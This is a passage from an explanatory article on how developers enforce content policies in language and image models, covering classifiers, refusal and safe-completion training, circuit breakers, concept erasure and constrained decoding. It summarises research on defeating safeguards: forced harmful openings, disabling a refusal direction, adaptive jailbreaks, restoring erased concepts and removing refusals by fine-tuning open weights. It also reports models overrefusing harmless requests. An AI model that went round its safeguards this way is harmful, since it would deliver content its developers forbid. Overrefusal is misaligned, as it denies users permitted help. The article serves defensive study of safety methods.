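# Enforcing content policy during generation or filtering afterward in text and image models

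## At what points can a content policy be enforced?

A content policy is a developer's set of rules on which outputs a text or image generator may not deliver. For example, a chatbot should not explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and an image service should not undress a real person on request. Enforcing these rules is a separate task from writing them.

Developers can enforce a content policy during generation or filter the output afterward. Methods that work during generation change which words or pixels the generator produces, either by retraining it or by intervening in its individual steps. An output filter leaves the generator unchanged and uses a separate classifier, a model that sorts its input into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden", to check what the generator has produced and withhold it if necessary. Large commercial systems usually combine the two, so users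 often cannot tell which part of the system issued a refusal.

### How the generators work

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, define such a model as an algorithm that takes the prompt and the output so far and returns a probability distribution over all possible tokens. Write $q$ for the user's prompt and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The next token $x_t$ then comes from

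$$p_\theta(x_t \mid q, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

The system draws a token from the model's probability distribution over possible next tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability may be on "Paris", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Because each step gives a probability for every possible token, a developer can enforce a policy by altering those options before the draw. Part of the answer is also readable well before the whole is finished, so a developer can check it during generation.

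Many image generators use diffusion instead. A diffusion model starts from an array of random numbers, like television static, and cleans it up over repeated steps. At each step, a neural network called the noise predictor estimates the noise in the current array, and the system uses that estimate to produce a slightly cleaner one (*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, 2025). A text encoder turns the user's words into vectors. In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) write the predictor as a function $\epsilon(z_t, t, c)$ of the noisy array $z_t$, the step $t$ and the prompt's vectors $c$, so the prompt influences every step. Developers train the predictor by adding known noise to real pictures and adjusting it to estimate that noise more accurately.

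Halfway through generation, a diffusion model has the whole image under heavy noise, while a text model has a readable first half of the text. A classifier trained on clear photographs can get little information from the noisy image in the early steps.

Not all image models use diffusion. The image generator that OpenAI (2025) built into GPT-4o is autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece as a language model produces text, whereas the company's earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model. Checks on the request and on the finished image transfer directly to an autoregressive generator, but methods that act on denoising steps do not.

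### One forbidden request through each system

A developer can enforce a content policy on a user's request before the model writes anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September 2026, describes a fast classifier that runs over the messages in every conversation to find those that touch on biology or cybersecurity, such as a question about how to scale up production of a toxin. Flagged messages go to a slower and more careful model. Other developers let an input check reject the request outright. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) notes that this avoids the computation of generating a response, but that the check can judge only the request. It may be unable to tell a student's question from a poisoner's if both use the same words.

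If the request passes, it goes to the model, which can itself be trained to follow the policy. OpenAI trained Astra not to produce biological, chemical or cybersecurity content that its policies disallow, and included adversarial examples (requests disguised to get past the training) to make the training harder to circumvent. Refusal training teaches a model to decline, while safe completion teaches it to give the most helpful answer that stays within policy, for example the toxin's medical history without the production method. OpenAI trained Astra separately from its classifiers, hoping that the two would not fail on the same requests.

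The next point of enforcement is token sampling. A developer who controls sampling can use constrained decoding, which excludes tokens at each step so that the text must satisfy a rule.

The policy can next be enforced on the partial answer. While Astra writes on sensitive subjects, small classifiers read its activations, the internal numbers the network computes to produce each token. When they find a pattern that tends to precede harmful content, the system pauses the stream of text to the user and a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the harm, generation stops. Otherwise, the stream resumes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) introduced this arrangement for two earlier models, Sol and Terra.

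The last point of enforcement is the complete response. The slower model in OpenAI's two-tier system assigns the response to a category of threat and blocks it if the category is high-risk. A filter at this point can also be an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the response together. Ball and colleagues note that output filters may be easier to build than prompt filters because they have this additional information. OpenAI can also restrict or ban the account, but that affects only the user's later requests.

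An image request follows a similar path but has different weak spots. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a system in which a language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it before the image generator receives anything. A second model then inspects the text and the photograph together, because a harmless photograph and a vague instruction can combine to produce a forbidden edit. The same model inspects the final image before the user can view it.

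Between those checks, developers can enforce the policy in the image model's weights or its denoising steps. In concept erasure, they fine-tune the model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. Guidance shifts each denoising step toward or away from some property without retraining. Safe Latent Diffusion, one of the methods Yuan and colleagues review, steers the process away from unsafe regions of the space in which the model represents prompts.

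These inner points matter more when the developer releases the model's weights. Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of its FLUX image models for anyone to download. It removes pornographic material from the training data, fine-tunes the models to suppress certain concepts, supplies filters with the release and requires users by licence to run filters of some kind. The company acknowledges in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that other people can run such models without safeguards, and that nobody can withdraw every copy once a flaw is found. Anyone with the weights can delete a filter or retrain the model, but retraining takes more skill.

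### Who decides, and when

Methods of enforcing a content policy can be classified by when they act and by whether they change the model itself. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers), groups them by whether they act before, during or after the model's own processing. Yuan and colleagues separate methods that alter the image model from methods that add an external model.

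| When the method acts | The generator produces something different | A separate judge lets the output through or stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | none | Input check |
| During generation | Refusal training, safe completion, concept erasure, constrained decoding, guidance | Streaming classifier |
| After generation | none | Output filter on the finished text or image |

Refusal training and concept erasure sit in the middle row because they take effect as the model writes or draws, even though the training happened months earlier. Constrained decoding is harder to place because its rule comes from outside the model, but it belongs on the left since it changes the text the user gets instead of withholding it.

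A streaming classifier is an output filter that scores a response while the generator is still producing it. Like other filters, it is separate from the generator, but like enforcement during generation, it acts before the output is finished. *PGuard* (2026) defines such a classifier precisely. The classifier takes the generator's internal states and returns, at each position $t$ in the text, a list of probabilities $r_t$, one for each category of risk. It flags the position if any probability exceeds its threshold. *PGuard* also scores the user's request, so it fills two cells of the table. Any comparison of filtering with enforcement during generation needs to state where it counts such systems, because otherwise the same result could support either side.

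### Three measures, and why none works alone

The bypass rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that obtain forbidden output. Overblocking is the refusal or withholding of output that the policy permits, and its rate is a share of permitted requests. Quality loss is the damage that enforcement does to the permitted output that users still receive, such as a vaguer answer or a picture that follows its prompt less closely. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the shared aim of work on image safety as suppressing unsafe content with the least harm to the model's general performance, which corresponds to a low bypass rate and little quality loss. A filter that only passes or blocks output cannot degrade what it passes, so all its errors on permitted material are overblocking. Methods that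 alter the generator can cause both overblocking and quality loss.

The bypass rate depends on which images are used as the denominator. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its policy, and an automated grader found that 685 of the images violated it. The checks on prompt and image together caught 658 of these and missed 27. The misses were 3.9% of the violating images, which measures the filters, and 0.9% of all the images, which measures the whole system. In a second mode, where the model reasons before drawing, the checks missed 12.5% of the violating images. The misses were still only about 0.8% of all the images, because the model had turned more of the adversarial requests into harmless pictures. Comparing the modes only by recall, the share of forbidden outputs that a filter catches, would therefore make the second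 look leakier, even though a slightly smaller share of all its images were violations that the checks missed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two bypass rates can be meaningfully compared only if they use the same definition of success, the same distribution of harmful goals and the same conditions for the attacker. The grader that decides what counts as a success must also be accurate, because its errors become errors in the rate. They argue that many published comparisons fail to meet one of these requirements.

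No measure is very informative by itself, because a developer can make any one of them perfect by letting the others get worse. For example, a system that refuses everything has a bypass rate of zero, and one with no safeguards never overblocks. Ball and colleagues have to exclude the first case before they can prove anything about filters, so their definition requires a filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability.

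Some models that do well on safety tests also refuse many harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking avoided unsafe answers to 96.1% of the most severe prompts, compared with 94.3% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it also refused about 30% of benign biology prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1%. Few users would consider the older model better on those figures. OpenAI similarly warns that GPT-6 Luna, a small model, may score well on jailbreak tests partly because it tends to refuse requests in general.

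One way to compare classifiers fairly is to hold their refusal rates equal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models, sets the classifiers it compares to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compares their bypass rates. This prevents a classifier from getting a better result just by being stricter overall.

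### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

A bypass rate also depends on whether the attacker can adapt to the defence. A fixed test set is a list of prompts that testers write once and run against every system. It takes little effort to run, is repeatable, and shows whether an old weakness has come back. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the particular defence and adjusts the attack based on how the defence responds.

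Scores on fixed prompt sets depend heavily on where the prompts come from. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 94.3% of the severe biology prompts in one set safely, but resisted only 10.3% of those in another, which attacker models had written to get past GPT models. GPT-6 Astra resisted 98.2% of the prompts in that second group. OpenAI describes the older models' low scores as expected, since the prompts were meant to defeat them. Astra's high score is limited as evidence because the prompts were not written to get past its defences. OpenAI did take half the prompts from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training data, which helps guard against a high score from memorisation.

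An attacker who keeps trying is also more likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A bypass rate of 1% per attempt becomes 63% over a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests fail every time and others nearly always work, but the formula shows why a rate per attempt should not be compared directly with a rate per determined attacker. In its adaptive tests of Astra, OpenAI counts the model as passing only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attempts.

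Defences that look strong on fixed test sets often fail once attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found the same weakness in two jailbreak defences and attributed it to the fact that only the attacker learns from repeated attempts.

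In OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6, its monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a fixed evaluation set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then attacked the safeguards over several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, which are single strategies that work across many forbidden requests, and it often needed only hours. Outside attackers would probably need longer because they don't have the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning or the live classifier feedback that OpenAI gave the institute.

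## How does fine-tuning build a policy into a model's weights?

A language model fresh from pretraining has learned only to continue text, and it will answer many harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model, and got harmful answers to 68.6%. The chat version, which Meta had fine-tuned, gave almost no harmful answers. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the model's weights, so the policy affects the probability of every token and no separate component has to run.

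### Examples, preferences and rewards

The simplest method is imitation. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a suitable refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for the response, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities given by a model with weights $\theta$. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

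which is small when the model gives each token of the target response a high probability. The data also has to include harmless requests with full answers, or the model may learn to refuse too much.

Imitation shows the model good responses but never tells it which responses are worse. Preference training does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, trains directly on the pairs. It compares the model with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage, through the quantity

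$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

which measures how much more or less likely training has made a response than it was at the start. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the response people preferred, such as a refusal to explain burglary, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected, such as the burglary instructions. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs in the dataset.

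At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both values of $\Delta$ are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times more likely and the instructions ten times less likely, the loss falls to about 0.49 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

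The loss comes from the RLHF objective, which maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the model's drift from its reference. The best model for a given reward $r$ satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, but it depends only on the request $x$, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same request.

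With both methods, the model learns the policy from responses that people write or rank rather than from its text, and those people may misread it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a habit often means collecting new labels.

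Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, put the policy into the reward instead. Their policy first assigns each category of request a type of response: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's distress, or compliance. They then break each type down into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response judges the user". A grading model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of a response $c$ to a prompt $p$, and the total reward is

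$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

The first term comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ so that a good refusal outranks a judgmental one, and both outrank the forbidden content. During reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and training shifts it toward those that score well on this reward. To change the policy, the developer edits the statements and refits the weights, which takes far less human labelling.

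The rule-based method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback and 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful. The human-feedback model was about as safe as the rule-based one but refused more harmless requests. The rule-based method also needs a capable grader. The largest grading model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

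### Training a model to reason over the policy

Even with rule-based rewards, the model has to infer the rules from the scores it gets. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then adds the relevant part of the policy before each training prompt, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. Next, OpenAI removes the policy text and fine-tunes the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers, as scored by a grader that has access to the policy.

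In one published example, o1, the first model trained this way, receives an encoded request with instructions meant to hide its purpose. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, recognises the trick, works through the relevant rule and refuses. In tests, o1 achieved a better trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and accepting harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models. Researchers have since trained weaker models to copy this kind of reasoning from stronger ones. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared possible teacher models and found that larger ones gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts. It attributes unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model.

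### From refusals to safe completions

A model that applies its policy carefully may still have only two options, to comply or to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Refusal training had taught o3 to base its decision on the apparent intent of the request, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

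Safe-completion training keeps the policy reasoning of deliberative alignment but gives the model three kinds of response to choose from. It can answer fully, give high-level guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores the response's safety $s_i$ and another its helpfulness $h_i$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

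$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i.$$

Suppose a complete answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives it a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that points to a licensed professional might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can. Minor violations lower the safety score $s_i$ without reducing it to zero, so the penalty grows with the severity of the harm.

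OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing, which now depends on whether the response would make a crime materially easier rather than whether the user wanted advice or instructions for one. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods, but it still refuses a user who announces an intention to hurt someone, even if the information is harmless.

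Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, the only intended difference was the safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged responses to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Comparison and measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
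|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts produced similar results. In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left it about the same elsewhere, except for a small decline on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. Unsafe answers also became less harmful. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to a set of biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

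The controlled pair is the better evidence, since much of GPT-5's advantage could come from it being a stronger model. The automated helpfulness scores are less convincing than the human reviewers' preferences. A flat refusal gets the lowest helpfulness score by definition, so a model that adds safety advice to its refusals gains points on malicious prompts almost automatically.

OpenAI has kept the approach and extended it to pictures in ChatGPT Images 2.0. Its main measure of how GPT-6 Astra handles disallowed content is the rate of safe completions. It also trained Astra to apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as high-risk. Other researchers have taken the same approach, though some want to keep the refusal itself. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves the boundary between accepted and refused requests and changes only what the model says in addition to refusing.

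### Why trained refusals are fragile

Trained refusals often begin with the same few words. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to harmful instructions. They suspected that safety training had changed little beyond these opening words, and tested this by making base models, which had no such training, begin with a refusal phrase. When Llama-2's base model had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has begun a refusal usually finishes it, because refusals in ordinary text continue that way.

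Qi and colleagues then took harmful answers that another model had written and measured, token by token, how far the chat models' probabilities differed from the base models'. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small afterward, which they call shallow safety alignment. In an extreme case, training could set the probability of a harmful answer's first token, $\pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)$, to 0 and leave the probability of the rest, given $h_1$, at 1. The whole answer would then have probability zero, but if anything got the model past the first token, it would produce the rest.

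Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to refuse at the start of an answer, because people do not write training examples in which an assistant gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that already refuses at the first word almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what would follow. When Qi and colleagues forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens in 57.0%. Repeated sampling under unusual settings, with the request unchanged, produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the same instructions.

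*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a similarly narrow mechanism inside 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. A model's activations at any point define a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers compared the average position for harmful instructions with the average for harmless ones and found, in every model, a single direction that controlled refusal. Suppressing that direction made the models answer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

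Disabling the direction raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 7B answered on a standard test from 7.0% to 79.2%. After the same change, Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% without its usual safety instructions, but only 22.6% with them.

Later work has complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two 2025 findings that many directions can control refusal and that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 types of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, requests the model cannot fulfil, and questions too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably, and some were nearly at right angles.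 Yet pushing the model along any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Suppressing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% for vague or impossible requests.

So refusal has more internal structure than Arditi and colleagues described, but a crude intervention can still switch off the safety part. A safer model doesn't have to refuse more harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, found almost no relation between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how vulnerable it is to attack. Both varied more with the developer's fine-tuning than with the model's architecture. Training can evidently change the two rates separately, although intervening on a single direction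 changes both at once.

### Attempts to make the training go deeper

Qi and colleagues wrote examples that normal training lacks, in which a response begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then breaks off into a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples mixed with ordinary instructions. This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% when the model was forced to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it was forced to begin with forty. The model's usefulness hardly changed. An attack that searches for a disruptive string to add to the prompt still worked on 18.4% of instructions, down from 36.5%.

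Several later methods build on this idea. DeRTa trains models to switch to refusal at different points in a response, as *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) explains. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages. Averaged over three models, its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100, and the models also resisted forced openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) avoids retraining by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and reading the model's activations there. Those activations separate harmful from harmless text far more clearly than activations at the response's own words, and the separation improves as the response gets longer.

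Circuit breakers act on the activations during training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that attackers can find endless ways to request a harmful answer, but that the model must pass through similar internal states to write it. They fine-tune the model to scramble those states. For harmful text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}, \text{rep}_{\text{cb}})\big),$$

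where $\text{rep}_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's activation vector, $\text{rep}_{\text{cb}}$ is the new model's, and the cosine measures how closely the two point the same way. The loss reaches zero when they are at right angles, at which point the new model can no longer use the old states to continue. A second loss, the distance between the two vectors on harmless text, keeps normal behaviour intact. The weight given to this second loss grows during training.

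Circuit breakers cut the average bypass rate for Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine kinds of attack and a set of plain requests. For forced openings, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model lost almost no performance on tests of general ability. But Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% success rate with an improved attack that requires access to the model's internals. Ordinary users of a hosted model lack that access, but in 2025 Nasr and colleagues also used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve defences, including circuit breakers.

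Latent adversarial training has a similar aim. The trainer looks for small changes to the model's activations that push it toward a harmful answer, then adjusts the weights until the model refuses despite them. One such change can have the same effect as many prompts, so the trainer doesn't have to find each prompt. In 2024 Sheshadri and colleagues reported that this method outperformed an earlier model trained against attack prompts and took far less computation. In 2025 Abbas and colleagues found that refusal in models trained this way was concentrated in even fewer directions in the activations. This made refusal harder to disable with a direction taken from another model, but easier to disable with one taken from the model itself.

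The defences with the best recent results also train against attacks, but at a larger scale. OpenAI trained Astra on data from automated attackers. In the company's own adaptive tests, Astra did better than earlier models, even against attackers that differed considerably from those used in training.

### Erasing a concept from an image model

A diffusion model has no words with which to refuse. Developers who want to enforce a policy in its weights usually try to make it unable to draw the forbidden thing. Gandikota and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in 2023. It starts with two copies of the model's noise predictor, a frozen one $\epsilon^*$ and one $\epsilon_\theta$ that it fine-tunes. For a concept $c$, such as "nudity", training minimises

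$$\left\| \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \Big(\epsilon^*(z_t,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon^*(z_t,t)\big]\Big)\right\|^2.$$

The term $\epsilon^*(z_t,t)$ is the frozen model's prediction with no prompt. The term in square brackets is the change in that prediction when the prompt names the concept. Subtracting this change, scaled by a strength $\eta$, gives a training target that points away from the concept. After training, a prompt for nudity moves each denoising step away from nudity. The method needs no new photographs because the frozen model supplies the targets.

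ESD works well on the concept it erases but much less well on a broad policy. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model from 2022. ESD removed 93% of nudity on prompts meant to produce it. But on a wider set of risky prompts, the share of unsafe images fell only from 27% to 20%, and for violence only from 32% to 26%. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) points out that fine-tuning builds in one definition of inappropriate content, while different countries and services need different ones. Erasure can also damage harmless concepts that the model learned together with the forbidden one. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, defences that suppressed nudity also spoiled the bedroom around it.

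Later tests cast doubt on whether erasure had removed the concepts. In 2023 Pham and colleagues examined seven erasure methods and recovered supposedly erased concepts from every one by changing only the input. The training had mostly cut the link between certain words and the concept, but the model could still draw it. Filtering the original training data does not fully prevent unwanted images either. On prompts that risked producing sexual content, Brack and colleagues found it in 29% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 23% of images from version 2.0, whose developers had filtered such material from the data.

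Newer methods respond to these failures in two ways. Adversarial erasure, the subject of *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), looks for inputs that bring the concept back and trains against those as well. Meng and colleagues leave the original model untouched and train a separate module, SafePatch, whose output is added to the noise prediction at each step:

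$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_p) + S_\phi(z_t,t,c_p,s).$$

Here $c_p$ is the prompt and $s$ is an instruction such as "add clothes to the person". The training data pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe picture that matches it in every other respect, so the module $S_\phi$ learns only the correction. Training on ordinary pictures keeps the module inactive on harmless prompts. SafePatch cut unsafe images on the wider prompt set to 7%, compared with 11% for SafeGen, the best of the other defences. Meng and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send prompts to a hosted service, but someone who had downloaded the model could leave the module out.

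### What happens when users can fine-tune the weights

A user who has a language model's weights can remove its refusals with very little training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens, where the model had previously refused. Their version trained with deeper alignment data was somewhat more durable but still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

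Users can also weaken refusals by accident. When the researchers trained the same model on harmless summaries of conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose to 23.4%. Gemma's rate barely changed in the same test, so the risk varies between models.

Qi and colleagues prevented most of this damage with a training loss that limits how far the first five tokens' probabilities can move from those of the original model. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on harmful examples with this loss, its rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Performance on the harmless tasks was mostly unaffected, although accuracy on a set of maths problems dropped from 41.7% to 37.4%. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can require customers to use this loss, but people who have downloaded the weights can fine-tune without it.

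Safeguards in open-weight models would have to survive whatever training the user chooses. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* proposes one such defence for models that write code, and cautions that good behaviour in tests may not reveal all the internal changes from harmful fine-tuning. Users can also interfere with refusal directly, without fine-tuning. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent open models from four families with their predecessors and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

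Fine-tuning can also restore concepts erased from image models. Suriyakumar and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen even when a diffusion model is fine-tuned on seemingly unrelated pictures. A hobbyist who adapts an open model to a new drawing style could therefore accidentally undo part of its safety training, and someone who wants the forbidden concept back can train the model on it directly.

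## How can rules be imposed on each word as a language model writes?

Fine-tuning can make a forbidden word very unlikely, but it never reduces the word's probability to exactly zero. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that a fine-tuned model can therefore still produce any text that the original model could. Constrained decoding fixes this by setting the probability of any rule-breaking token to zero before each draw.

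### Turning a rule into a list of allowed tokens

The system needs a quick way to tell which tokens would break the rule. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) compile the rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads text one character at a time. It begins in a set state and, after each character, uses a table to look up the next state from the current state and that character. A text satisfies the rule if the automaton ends in a state marked as accepting. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a dead state as one from which the automaton cannot reach an accepting state. If a token would take the automaton into a dead state, no continuation could satisfy the rule, so the system excludes that token.

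Willard and Louf give the example of a rule that allows only decimal numbers, with a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the rule excludes "A" and allows the other four. If the model draws ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain. If it draws "1" instead, the same four tokens are still allowed.

Excluding tokens in this way is called masking. The system sets the probabilities of the excluded tokens to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they again add up to 1. If $V_t$ is the set of allowed tokens at step $t$, each of them gets the probability

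$$P_{\text{mask}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in V_t} P(v \mid x_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "A", 0.3 to "42" and 0.1 to "1". Masking "A" raises "42" to 0.75 and "1" to 0.25, and the system draws from those two.

Testing the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, since even GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf work out the allowed tokens for each state of a finite automaton in advance, so each step needs only a look-up. A finite automaton cannot track brackets nested to unlimited depth, which most programming languages require. For these languages, developers use a context-free grammar and an automaton that also tracks which structures are still open. Earlier tools took tens of minutes to prepare a common grammar. Park et al., in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, made this preparation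 about 18 times faster.

A rule imposed on each word can guarantee the form of an answer but not its accuracy. Willard and Louf asked a GPT-2 model what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, it wrote that he was born in about 1895 near Paris. When a rule required a four-digit year beginning with 19, it answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

### Which policies can be written as rules

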